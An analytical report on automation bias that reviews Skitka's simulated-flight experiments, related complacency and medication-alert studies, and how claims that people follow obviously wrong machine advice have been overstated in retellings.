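# Do people accept obviously wrong choices from machines? The studies of autopilots, spell-checkers and language models

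## What is claimed, and what "obviously wrong" can mean

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The term comes from research on airline cockpits in the 1990s, when computers had begun to report faults and recommend fixes but pilots still made the final decision. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, wanted to know whether people still looked at their other instruments once a computer monitored the aircraft. Other researchers have since looked for the same habit in hospitals, in missile crews and, more recently, in people who use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

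The term often comes with a stronger claim, that people accept a machine's choice even when it is obviously wrong. Autopilots and spell-checkers are the usual examples. This strong wording dates back at least to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), a trade-press article about Skitka's experiments that describes cockpit computers "pumping out blatantly misleading information". Similar wording was applied to artificial intelligence by 2019, when Matthew Lungren of Stanford, quoted in Axios' *In AI we trust — too much*, described physicians who followed a model's advice "even when it was pretty clearly wrong in some cases".

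A more academic version of the claim appears in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which says that users may go along with an algorithm's recommendation "even in simple cases when it is clearly wrong". The source cited is *What If an AI Told You That 2+2 Is 5?*, a 2020 conference paper by Yotam Liel and Lior Zalmanson on conformity to algorithmic recommendations, not a study of autopilots or spell-checkers. (Zalmanson is also an author of the co-writing paper.) The next sentence introduces automation bias, with three references to older research on automation, so a hurried reader could easily credit the cockpit studies with a finding about simple cases. The co-writing experiment doesn't test the claim either. Its 1,506 participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, and a suggestion on that question can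 be slanted but hardly wrong in the way a sum can.

The numbers have also changed in the retelling. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) reports that people in the experiments of Skitka and colleagues followed incorrect automation at rates "approaching 100%". Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives an average of 3.92 errors in six opportunities, or about 65 percent, and fewer than a quarter of the students followed the machine all six times. The same research programme did find a rate near 100 percent, but among airline pilots who received a false fire warning in a simulator. Aviation Today reported the two studies side by side, and they may have been confused with each other.

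### Omission, commission and their neighbours

In this report, an aid is any machine that flags, advises or suggests while a person makes the final decision. Skitka distinguishes two errors that people make when using an aid. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out. A commission error is following the aid's recommendation even though other available information shows it is wrong.

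A pilot makes an omission error if the oil pressure in one engine drops, the warning system gives no message, and the pilot flies on without reading the gauge that shows the drop. A pilot makes a commission error if the warning system reports a fire in a healthy engine and the pilot shuts the engine down with normal gauges in view. People can make the same two kinds of error with a spell-checker. If a writer types "form" for "from", the spell-checker leaves it unmarked because "form" is a word, and sending the letter with the mistake in it is an omission error. If the spell-checker underlines a correctly spelled surname and suggests a common noun, accepting the suggestion is a commission error.

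Under Skitka's full definition, people make a commission error when they follow a machine's directive either "at the expense of verifying it" against other information or in spite of contradicting indications. The term therefore covers both somebody who never looked at the gauges and somebody who looked, saw the contradiction and followed the machine anyway. Skitka later used written scenarios to find out which of the two lay behind the errors in her flight experiments. The results suggested to her that people had failed to check the other sources, not that they had read and discounted them.

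Later papers define commission errors more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines one as following incorrect directions from the automation, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software for security holes, uses much the same definition. Neither requires that contrary information be available. A traveller who follows a wrong train time from a chatbot, with no timetable to consult, makes a commission error under these definitions but not under Skitka's.

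Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, cite Skitka's work but depart further from Skitka's definitions. They describe omission as choosing not to verify a response, and commission as acting on a response even if it contradicts one's own knowledge. Under these definitions, a person who copies a false date from a chatbot without opening the encyclopedia on the desk makes an omission error, which Skitka would count as a commission error. The contradicting evidence is also now in the user's memory instead of on the instrument panel. This is a substantial change because anyone can read a gauge, but two users of the same chatbot may know quite different things. This report uses Skitka's definitions from here on.

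Complacency means checking an automated system too rarely because it usually works. A complacent operator can go for months without an error if the machine does not fail in that time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. If they are right, much of what looks like excessive trust in machines results from how people divide their attention.

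Over-reliance means following an aid more often than its reliability (the share of cases in which it is right) and the effort of checking it justify. *Trusting the Tool* contrasts over-reliance with disuse, the opposite failing, which false alarms often cause. One commission error does not establish over-reliance. A clerk who accepts every suggestion from a spell-checker that is right 99 times in 100 will let through one bad correction per hundred. Whether the clerk should have checked all hundred depends on how long each check takes and how much harm a wrong word does.

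### What "autopilot" means in these studies

The experiments behind the claim seldom concern an autopilot in the usual sense of a device that steers the aircraft. Skitka lists flying the plane among the tasks that flight computers had taken over, along with calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and detecting faults, but the aid in her own experiments did not steer. It displayed messages in one corner of a screen, stating that an event had occurred and which button to press, while students kept the aircraft symbol on target with a joystick. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots in "glass cockpits", where screens have replaced many of the dials. The false fire warning that people often cite when retelling this research came from the engine indication and crew alerting system, a display that reports on the engines but leaves the crew to operate the switches.

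The distinction matters because a device that steers gives no advice for anyone to accept. When it goes wrong, the human failing is usually that nobody was watching. Kahn and colleagues include Tesla's Autopilot, which steers, among their cases and classify it under omission. In the first fatal American crash involving the system, in 2016, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. The driver had also ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, so the case fits poorly with the view that people do whatever machines tell them. Similarly, a spell-checker that underlines words is an aid in the sense used here, but autocorrect, which replaces words as the writer types, is closer to a device that steers.

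### Three meanings of "obviously wrong"

In an invented case, similar to one that Skitka gave students on paper, a twin-engine aircraft shudders and an alarm signals a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. The pilot shuts down engine 1. If the gauges were right, was the alarm obviously wrong?

The error was checkable, meaning that the pilot could have detected it by looking at information within reach. It was checkable whether or not the pilot looked, because the gauges were on the panel, and an investigator can establish that afterwards from the cockpit layout. The layout does not show what the pilot was thinking. A pilot who went straight from the alarm to the switch skipped a check, perhaps because they trusted the alarm or because the aircraft was shaking and there seemed to be no time.

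"Obviously wrong" may instead refer to a noticed conflict, in which the pilot had registered that the alarm and gauges disagreed. Glancing at the gauges is not enough, since a pilot can look at a dial without taking in the reading. A pilot who noticed the conflict and still shut down engine 1 chose one source over the other. Most people would judge that more harshly than a skipped check, but the judgement should depend on how reliable the two sources were. Suppose the alarm picks the right engine 99 percent of the time and the gauges 80 percent, the two fail independently, and exactly one engine is at fault, with each equally likely beforehand. When they disagree, the chance that the alarm is right and the gauges wrong is proportional to 0.99 × 0.20, or 0.198, and the chance of the reverse to 0.01 × 0.80, or 0.008. The odds favour the alarm by about 25 to 1, so following it was a reasonable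 choice even if it turned out to be wrong. Students in Skitka's flight experiments could not offer this defence, because the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not always accurate.

Whether an error is obvious also depends on how difficult the problem is. An item is easy if people almost always get it right without the aid. To test whether the engine case qualifies, researchers could disconnect the alarm, show the same gauges to a hundred comparable pilots and count how many choose to shut down engine 2. If 98 do, the item is easy, and the pilot with the alarm gave up an answer that nearly any colleague would have reached. If the needles differ only slightly and just 60 choose engine 2, the alarm's error is still checkable, but calling it obvious would be unfair to the pilot.

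The published versions of the claim do not all mean the same thing. The "simple cases" of Jakesch and colleagues sound like easy items. Kahn and colleagues write of people who favour a system's output "even in the face of contradictory information", which suggests that these people noticed the conflict, although someone who never looked at the information would probably get the same label. One of their own examples fits none of the three meanings well. A faulty accounting system at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The evidence against the system included the improbability that hundreds of them had turned to theft and fraud, something no single indicator showed. Lungren's remark to Axios could mean that the error was clear to the physicians at the time or only to the researchers afterwards.

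The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons why people follow incorrect advice: they overlook cues that signal an error, or they regard the automation as superior to their own judgement. The first reason loosely fits people who never looked, and the second loosely fits people who looked and followed anyway, but the second can also explain why people never looked, since those who think the machine superior have little reason to look.

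### What people do without the machine

People make mistakes without computers too, so to tell whether a machine caused an error, we need an unaided baseline, meaning how well comparable people do on the same items without the aid. Suppose 30 of 100 writers overlook a wrong word that the spell-checker left unmarked. The spell-checker may not be responsible, because just as many might have overlooked the word with the software off. If only 10 of 100 overlook it unaided, the software accounts for about 20 of the 30 misses.

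Skitka built such a comparison into one of her experiments with students. Half of the 80 participants had a monitoring aid, half had none, and both groups faced the same events. The aid gave no message on six of those events, so everyone had to rely on the instruments alone. If the students with the aid missed more of the six, the difficulty of the events could not be the cause.

This comparison is not available for commission errors. They are "only logically possible", as Skitka puts it, where there is an aid, because without one there is no false instruction to follow. A student who has normal gauges and no message has no reason to press anything, so the unaided rate would be close to zero. Comparing 65 percent with that rate would show that false instructions have an effect, but not that the effect depends on their coming from a machine, since a human co-pilot calling out the same instruction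 might have had the same effect. Skitka also suggests that a simple preference for action over inaction could have produced the same errors, because the aid in her earlier experiments always recommended doing something, while the gauges generally implied doing nothing or doing something else.

Some tasks allow a partial substitute. If a person would have to choose even without the machine, an experimenter can count how many people make a particular wrong choice unaided and how many more make it when the machine recommends it. The shuddering aircraft is such a task, because one engine has failed and the pilot has to pick one with or without an alarm. A multiple-choice question is another. A false fire warning during a quiet flight is not, since nobody would otherwise have thought of touching the engines. Skitka's student flights were closer to the quiet flight, and she reported their commission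 rate descriptively, without an unaided group for comparison.

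## Students flying a simulated task with a fallible monitoring aid

Skitka ran the experiment behind the 65 percent figure with Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA's Ames Research Center. The experiment included an unaided group, so its results show how many errors the aid prevented as well as how many it caused, though retellings tend to include only the latter.

### The task

Each student sat alone in a cubicle in front of a 14-inch colour monitor divided into four quadrants. A target circle drifted in the top right, and the student used a joystick to keep it lined up with the aircraft symbol. This tracking task never stopped and took the most attention. A map in the lower right showed the aircraft as a pink square moving past red and blue triangles. When the square reached a triangle, the student pressed the button of the same colour, as if radioing a position to the ground. The lower left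 held a set of gauges with red zones at either end. If one gauge entered a red zone, the student pressed the button for that gauge. If three did so together, the student pressed a reset button instead. After ten seconds the gauges returned to normal on their own, and the student could no longer respond.

The aid's messages appeared in the top left, directly above the gauges. To check a message about a gauge, a student only had to look down.

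There were eight flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds each, with 100 events in all, or one every 40 seconds on average. The aid announced 88 of them correctly. It gave no message for six, and for the other six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Each set of six contained two map events, two single-gauge events and two three-gauge events.

In a questionnaire after the flights, all the aided students remembered that the gauges were always accurate. Three of the 40 wrote that the aid was completely reliable too, but also estimated that it had sometimes failed. After each of two practice flights, students saw how well they had done. Skitka mentions no such feedback during the eight flights that counted, so a student who followed a wrong directive may never have learned that it was wrong.

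### What the students missed and what they followed

With the aid, students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent. Without it, they missed only 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent, so the events were easy to catch unaided.

The scoring was lenient, since any button press, right or wrong, counted as noticing the event. A miss meant that the student had not reacted at all. The 3 percent therefore makes the unaided group look slightly better than it was. Unaided students scored about 82 percent on the 88 ordinary events, where only a correct response counted, although nothing on their screens set those events apart from the other six. The stricter scoring probably explains some of the gap. The mix of events may explain more of it, because single-gauge events made up a third of the six but well over half of the 88.

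The average of 3.92 wrong directives followed out of six covers very different people. Skitka's percentages correspond to these numbers of students, out of the 39 whose results she analysed:

| Wrong directives followed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

On average, the students followed the directives 65 percent of the time, but that figure describes few of them well. Nearly half followed five or six of the directives, and about a quarter followed two or fewer. Only one student resisted all of them.

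Some of the aid's wrong directives reported that a gauge was in the red when it was not. Others named the wrong button for a real event. In Skitka's example, the aid told students to press something other than reset for a three-gauge event, although they had learned to press reset and had done so successfully many times. She calls such directives "patently wrong". The journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), reports in its abstract that students followed the aid even when it contradicted their training.

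This is the closest the student flights come to the popular claim, though it still falls some way short. The message was obviously wrong to anyone who knew that three gauges were in the red. But a student busy with the joystick could have read the message and pressed the button it named without noticing the gauges, and so without knowing that the message conflicted with the training. Skitka also gives only one average for all six directives, so the share of students who pressed the wrong button in a three-gauge event is unknown.

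### Were the students better off without the aid?

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. Yet according to the 1999 abstract, participants without automation "out-performed their counterparts" who had the aid "on a monitoring task". Someone who read only the abstract would conclude that the aid made people worse at the job.

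Both statements can be true because they cover different events. Skitka's NASA report gives enough figures to break the totals down:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct, with aid | Correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Gave no message | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The abstract's statement is true for the six unannounced events, but not for the total or for the 88 ordinary events, where the aided students were ahead by 11.

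Skitka's report does not give the 6 in the bottom right of the breakdown, which is the number needed to reach the unaided total, apart from a rounding difference of 0.01. The unaided students seem to have received full marks for six events on which they had no wrong directive to follow. Without those six events, the aided students lead by about 9 points out of 94 instead of 5 out of 100. Skitka describes the aid's benefit as a modest improvement "across all non-error events", but the figures she quotes for it are the totals for all 100 events. The improvement on the non-error events alone was much more than modest, with scores of 94 percent with the aid and 82 percent without it.

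Aviation Today's article gave the 65 percent, the 41 percent and the 3 percent, and added that neither aided result came close to that of volunteers who relied on their instruments alone. Those statements are correct for the 12 events on which the experimenters made the aid fail, but the article leaves out the 88 ordinary events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise cites research on aviation and task monitoring for both kinds of error but does not mention the cases in which the system was right.

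Whether the aid was worth having depends on how often it fails. It raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points on each ordinary event and lowered it by about 51 points on each event where it failed, averaged over the two kinds of failure and counting the unaided students' full marks. If students had behaved the same way however reliable the aid was, it would have stopped improving their overall score once it failed on roughly one event in five. In the experiment it failed on about one in eight. This calculation treats every event as equally important, which is reasonable for a task with coloured triangles. In an aircraft, missing a single engine failure could matter more than reporting any number of waypoints promptly.

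Skitka also remarks that people performed "almost exactly at the level of reliability" of the aid, which was right on 88 events out of 100. This match was a coincidence and doesn't show that the students simply did whatever the aid told them. A student who did that would have scored 88 points on the ordinary events and none on the other 12. The real students lost about five points on the ordinary events, where the aid had given them the right answer, and gained between five and six on the events where it had failed.

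Another figure that has been repeated elsewhere needs correcting. In her discussion, Skitka writes that aided students had "only a 65% accuracy rate" on the six unannounced events, against 97 percent for unaided students. But the aided students missed 2.44 of the six events on average, so they noticed 59 percent. The 65 percent is almost certainly the share of wrong directives that students followed (3.92 out of six), misreported as an accuracy rate for the events. The abstract of Skitka's report contains the same sentence. Aviation Today's figure of 41 percent for missed events matches her results rather than her discussion.

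### What the students thought of the aid

On average, the aided students underrated the aid, yet they followed most of its wrong directives. They thought that it had announced about 81 percent of events and that about 82 percent of its directives had been right, while Skitka puts the true figure at 94 percent for each. Their estimates therefore don't show that they made these errors because they believed the machine could hardly fail.

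Within the group, students' opinions of the aid did correlate with their errors. The higher a student's estimate of how often the aid had given an inappropriate directive, the fewer errors that student had made, with a correlation of −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors. Students who thought the aid more reliable therefore made more errors. Skitka reports the reverse, writing that those who felt the aid was most reliable "were the least likely" to make errors. She finds the overall picture "somewhat contradictory" because students who said that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them off-load responsibility, had made more errors, but these findings are consistent with the correlations when the sign is read correctly. The slip is understandable because the questionnaire asked about failures, so a negative correlation with estimated failures is a positive one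 with perceived reliability.

The strongest of these correlations, 0.66, was between commission errors and the belief that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. Skitka draws on this to argue that people hand part of the job to the machine, much as they might to a colleague. This is plausible, but the students filled in the questionnaire after flying. Those who caught the aid in a mistake avoided the error and would remember more failures than those who made the error because they never checked. Errors would therefore correlate with estimated failures even if opinions of the aid had no influence on who checked it. Students who had pressed whatever button the aid named may also have concluded afterwards that it must have been in charge.

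The aided students did not track significantly better with the joystick than the unaided students, and both groups rated the task equally difficult and reported equal effort. If the aid freed some attention, Skitka's measurements don't show that the students spent it on the joystick or on anything else.

Skitka concluded that omission errors result from having an automated aid and not from a "general tendency toward complacency". The first claim is well supported, because the two groups faced the same six events and their error rates differed by a factor of more than ten. The unaided group's results also rule out complacency in the sense of general inattention, but the aided group's errors are what we would expect if complacency means too little checking of a machine that usually works.

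### A partner, a prompt and a warning

In a second experiment, Skitka tested three simple remedies at once to see whether they might prevent these errors. Of the 144 students she recruited, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, and every crew had the aid. As before, the aid missed six events and gave six wrong directives, now spread over four flights.

Skitka had reasons to doubt that two people would spot more problems than one. Psychologists had found that people often try less hard in a group, a tendency known as social loafing. In one experiment, three-person groups watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. In her own experiment, each pair had a pilot, who handled the joystick and all the buttons, and a co-pilot, who helped watch the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's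 other duties.

The second remedy was a prompt. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive from the aid.

The third was training, which came in three versions. Some crews learned only that they could check the aid against the gauges and the map, as students in the earlier experiments had. Others learned that they must check every directive. The last group received the same order and an explanation of automation bias, including what omission and commission errors are and how people come to make them.

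Neither the partner nor the prompt made a significant difference to either kind of error. Crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Training affected only the second number:

| Training | Wrong directives followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Told that they must check, and taught about the two errors | 2.59 |

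The figure in the first row is very close to the 3.92 of the earlier experiment, so the basic finding held with new students. Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors by about a third, but even these crews followed more than 40% of the wrong directives.

The abstract of the journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), also reports that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A 1998 conference abstract reports the reverse, with omission errors falling. The NASA report, which gives the group averages, agrees with the journal version, so the conference abstract is probably mistaken.

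Skitka concludes that explaining the errors works and ordering people to check does not, but her data support a weaker conclusion. She reports an F statistic of 12.80 for the effect of training, which compares the differences between groups with the spread within them. The averages and standard deviations in the report give a value of about 3.8, if each kind of training had a third of the 96 crews. That would still be statistically significant, and so would the difference between the crews who had the explanation and those who heard only that they could check. The difference between the explanation and the order alone, with averages of 2.59 and 3.31, would not be. The order may have helped a little, but the experiment was too small to tell.

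The same caution applies to the partner. With 48 crews in each group, the study could easily have failed to detect a co-pilot who prevented an average of half an error in six. The co-pilot also had a lot of arithmetic to do, so the result is weak evidence about a second person whose only job is to watch the gauges. The NASA group's parallel study with professional crews had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

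It is less surprising that the prompt and the order did not reduce omission errors, because both concern directives and an omission error happens when there is no directive to verify. The explanation did not reduce them either, even though it covered the need to watch the instruments when the aid gave no message. People may find it easier to remember to doubt a message on the screen than to remember, every few seconds for half an hour, to look for something the aid has not reported.

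Experience of failure may teach more than a warning does. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two earlier experiments from Manzey's laboratory in which an aid diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. In one of them 21 percent of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis, and in the other 75 percent. The tendency to accept a diagnosis without checking it properly was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training. Skitka's students had heard that the aid could fail, but hearing it is not the same as being caught out by it. The range from 21 to 75 percent is also a reason not to treat her 65 percent as a constant of human nature. (The two measures differ, since Manzey's is the share of people who made the error and Skitka's is the share of wrong directives that people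 followed.)

### Steady and unsteady machines

Skitka kept the aid's failure rate low throughout and always gave the students something else to do. An earlier experiment on complacency varied both conditions. Aviation researchers had suspected complacency for some time but had not measured its effects. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, cites a 1981 paper by Wiener for the concern that pilots might come to rely too much on automated systems.

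Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a desktop simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed, so every miss was a chance for an omission error. The routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed high or stayed low throughout for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

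After about 20 minutes, participants whose aid had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those whose aid kept changing in reliability. The researchers took this as the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. The constant group included people whose aid was consistently poor, which casts doubt on the idea that people stop checking only because a machine has earned their trust. Predictable behavior from the machine may be enough for people to settle into a routine. The result also suggests that occasional visible failures keep people checking.

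When the same monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the aid's reliability varied. They could evidently see the failures, but not reliably while they were also steering and managing fuel.

Skitka's student flights had the conditions under which Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures poorly. The joystick needed constant attention, the aid failed at a low rate throughout, and the flights lasted more than an hour in total. Her experiment had no group whose only task was to watch the gauges with the aid. Going by the 1993 result, such a group would have missed far fewer than 41 percent of the unannounced events, so that figure should not be applied to people who have a single decision to make and enough time to make it.

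Divided attention is probably not the whole explanation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people with a single task, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer on scans. Those judgements are hard even for specialists, though, and being unsure what a scan shows is a reason to rely on the machine that a student looking at a needle in a red zone doesn't have.

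## Do people overlook the contradiction or overrule it?

Skitka's flight experiments recorded which buttons students pressed but not where they looked, so they can't show whether a student who followed a wrong directive had skipped the gauges or had read them and obeyed the aid anyway. Skitka calls the first a "short-circuited analysis" and the second discounting. Anyone who wants to prevent these errors needs to know which occurred, because a better display might help people who don't look at the gauges but would do little for people who read them and trust the computer more.

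### Three decisions on paper

To separate the two explanations, Skitka gave students written emergencies in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. She told them what each indicated and how reliable each was, so they did not have to check the gauges themselves, and asked what they would do. If students still favoured the computer, they would be discounting the gauges; otherwise, the errors in the flights more likely came from not looking at the gauges.

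The aeroplane scenario, which 70 students read, resembled the case of the shuddering aircraft described earlier: the computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Students first had to state correctly what each source recommended, so nobody could miss the conflict. They then made 18 choices about the same emergency. The choices differed only in the reliability of the computer (50, 80 or 90 percent), the reliability of the gauges (the same three levels) and the distance to the nearest airport. (Skitka's text sometimes gives the highest level as 99 percent.)

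In one of these choices, the computer was right 50 percent of the time, the gauges were right 80 percent of the time, and the airport was far away. A student scored +1 for turning off engine 1, as the computer recommended, and −1 for turning off engine 2, as the gauges indicated. Skitka then averaged each student's 18 scores. Since each source was the more reliable one equally often, students with no preference for either should average about zero as a group.

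The other two scenarios worked the same way. In one, a driver's dashboard computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating. In the other, a nuclear plant shift supervisor's computer and gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was losing coolant flow. The last column below converts the average score into a share of choices.

| Scenario | Students | Average score | Choices that followed the computer |
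|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 70 | 0.01 | 50.5% |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 49.5% |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 | 52% |

None of the three averages differs significantly from zero. The aeroplane result is fairly precise. Given the spread Skitka reports, the true share for students like these is probably between 46 and 55 percent. The range for the nuclear plant is wider, about 44 to 60 percent.

In the aeroplane scenario, the great majority of students followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference. The students were therefore not choosing at random, which would also have produced an average of zero.

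Individual averages in that scenario, however, formed two peaks, at −0.33 and +0.33, rather than clustering around zero. Skitka takes this as a sign that some people systematically prefer computers and others prefer gauges. In six of the 18 choices, though, the two sources were equally reliable. A student who otherwise always followed the more reliable source would score +0.33 by siding with the computer in all six ties, or −0.33 by siding with the gauges. Other patterns can produce the same averages, but the simplest reading is that most students had a favourite source and relied on that preference only when the two were equally reliable.

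Skitka also looked for personality traits linked to favouring computers. In each scenario one trait correlated weakly with following the computer, at 0.26 or 0.27, but the trait differed each time: closed-mindedness, then intolerance of ambiguity, then a preference for order. All three come from a questionnaire about how much people want definite answers, so that desire may be weakly related to following the computer. But she tested many measures on small groups, and one weak correlation per study could easily be chance.

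### A preference for doing something

In the aeroplane scenario, both sources called for action because each indicated an engine that needed turning off. In the other two scenarios, only one source called for action. Half of the students read that the computer had raised the alarm and the gauges were normal, and the other half read the reverse. This let Skitka test whether people follow aids partly because aids tend to recommend action.

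The effect was large. At the nuclear plant, students chose to shut the reactor down in about 68 percent of cases when the computer signalled a shutdown and 69 percent when the gauges did (converted from average scores of 0.36 and −0.38). In the car, too, students were more inclined to follow a source when it signalled a stop. But when the computer signalled a stop and was the less reliable source, their choices still favoured the gauges on average.

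Much of this looks like ordinary prudence, though Skitka describes it as a bias that leads some people to act against the reliability figures. Suppose the computer, right 80 percent of the time, reports overheating, and the gauges, right 90 percent of the time, show nothing wrong. If the two err independently and overheating was as likely as not beforehand, there is still about a 31 percent chance that the reactor is overheating. The chance is much lower if overheating is rare, but a supervisor could still prefer a few hours without electricity to a small risk of meltdown. The students' choices varied with the stakes. They favoured a shutdown more strongly when a mistake could release radioactivity, and favoured stopping the car in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one.

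### Why Skitka concluded that people fail to look

She argued by elimination. Students in the flights followed most of the wrong directives, whereas students who were explicitly told about the contradiction showed no general preference for the computer. She reasoned that the difference must be whether people had taken in the other source at all. She found this encouraging because designers can make gauges more conspicuous, whereas she thought the problem would have been nearly impossible to fix if people had been discounting the gauges.

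The inference is reasonable but indirect. The scenario text included the line "You check your engine gauges", so students did not have to decide to look. The scenarios can therefore show what people choose once they know about a conflict, but not whether they would have discovered it. Students also had no joystick, no engine that might really fail, and no hour's experience of an aid that had nearly always been right. Cockpit instruments are not labelled with their reliability, but the scenarios gave it as percentages. Little else changed across the eighteen versions of the emergency, which made it plain that the experimenter cared about those percentages.

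People might overrule the gauges because they overestimate the computer, but stating how reliable each one is prevents that. The students in the flights probably did not make this mistake often, since they underestimated the computer and remembered that the gauges were always accurate.

The preference for action is a more serious problem for Skitka's conclusion. Most wrong directives in the flights probably resembled the nuclear scenario in which the computer raised the alarm, because the aid told students to press a button when the gauges gave no reason to. In that scenario, students followed the computer about two thirds of the time, with the contradiction in full view. They had no special regard for computers, since they were equally ready to follow the gauges, but they noticed the conflict and still did what the computer recommended. Some students in the flights may have done the same.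 They had less reason to, because they knew the gauges were infallible, but an unnecessary button press also has far milder consequences than a reactor shutdown. Skitka herself called for tests of the preference for action in flight simulations, where the circumstances would be more realistic.

### Looking without taking in

The two explanations also don't cover every case. A person can look at a clock and a moment later be unable to say what time it is. An operator who looks at a gauge this way has neither skipped the check nor overruled the gauge.

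This case fits the attention-based account that Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe how this might happen. Each correct recommendation raises the operator's trust a little, and the operator puts slightly less effort into the next check. Because the aid is usually right, the reduced effort has no bad consequences, and the operator learns that checking less is safe. A visible failure lowers trust and makes checks seem worthwhile again. If the aid fails while attention is low, the operator may not call up the contradicting information, or may call it up out of habit without processing it.

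Reichenbach and colleagues tested this with 88 engineering students on the simulated life-support system from Manzey's earlier experiments. An aid diagnosed faults in the system, and the students could confirm or reject each diagnosis. Before using the aid, they had practised diagnosing faults by hand for about four hours and passed a test. The experimenters warned them always to cross-check the aid's diagnoses. The students also had two small side tasks, recording carbon dioxide levels every minute and clicking an icon whenever it appeared.

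Unlike the gauges in Skitka's flights, each reading here stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the software could log which readings each student had opened. After either five or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. As soon as the student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked the student what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how those readings related to one another.

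Eleven of the 88 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings needed to check it. The other five had, but four of them could report little or nothing of what they had seen. That leaves one student who apparently knew of the contradiction and followed the machine anyway. Eleven errors are too few for firm percentages, and a student who had knowingly ignored a reading might claim to have forgotten it. Still, this is better evidence than the paper scenarios, because these students actually made the error while busy with a task. It supports Skitka's view that discounting is rare.

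Earlier experiments from the same laboratory can give a different impression, depending on who is counted. Reichenbach and colleagues report that up to half of the people who made a commission error in those experiments had opened everything they needed. Manzey and colleagues, describing the same research, report that only a minority of the people who had opened everything made the error. Both can be true, and neither means that people who check are as likely to go wrong as people who don't.

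The results support some parts of the attention account better than others. Seeing the aid fail earlier had a clear effect, since only two of the 44 students who had seen a failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, against nine of the 44 who had not. There is less evidence of a gradual slide into carelessness. Among students who had seen no failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but they did not check significantly less over time, and 20 correct diagnoses led to no more errors than five. Even this group opened 92 percent of the necessary readings on average, compared with 97 percent in the other group. Two hours may be too short for carelessness to show, especially just after a warning to cross-check everything.

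Prescribing software provides a larger set of logged errors. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) describes an experiment in which 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed drugs for fictional patients. In some cases the software raised a false alert about a safe drug and gave no alert about a dangerous one. The students could open a drug reference with one click, and they knew to believe it over an alert if the two disagreed.

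False alerts appeared in 227 cases. Students followed the alert 83 percent of the time when they had not opened the drug's reference and 46 percent of the time when they had. Students who had opened the reference, which contradicted the alert, made 51 of the 147 commission errors, or about 35 percent.

That is far too many to ignore, but the log doesn't show why those 51 cases happened. Lyell and colleagues suspect that many students looked at the references without taking them in, and they found that students who followed false alerts had spent a smaller share of their time on the references than students who made no such error. Nobody questioned the students straight after each decision, as Reichenbach and colleagues did with their participants, so some may have understood the reference but trusted the alert more, while others may have misread it. A page about a drug is harder to interpret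 than a needle in a red zone, and even with the alerts switched off, 35 percent of the students who opened the reference for a dangerous drug went on to prescribe it. The gap between 83 and 46 percent probably also overstates the effect of opening the reference, because students who already doubted an alert had more reason to look.

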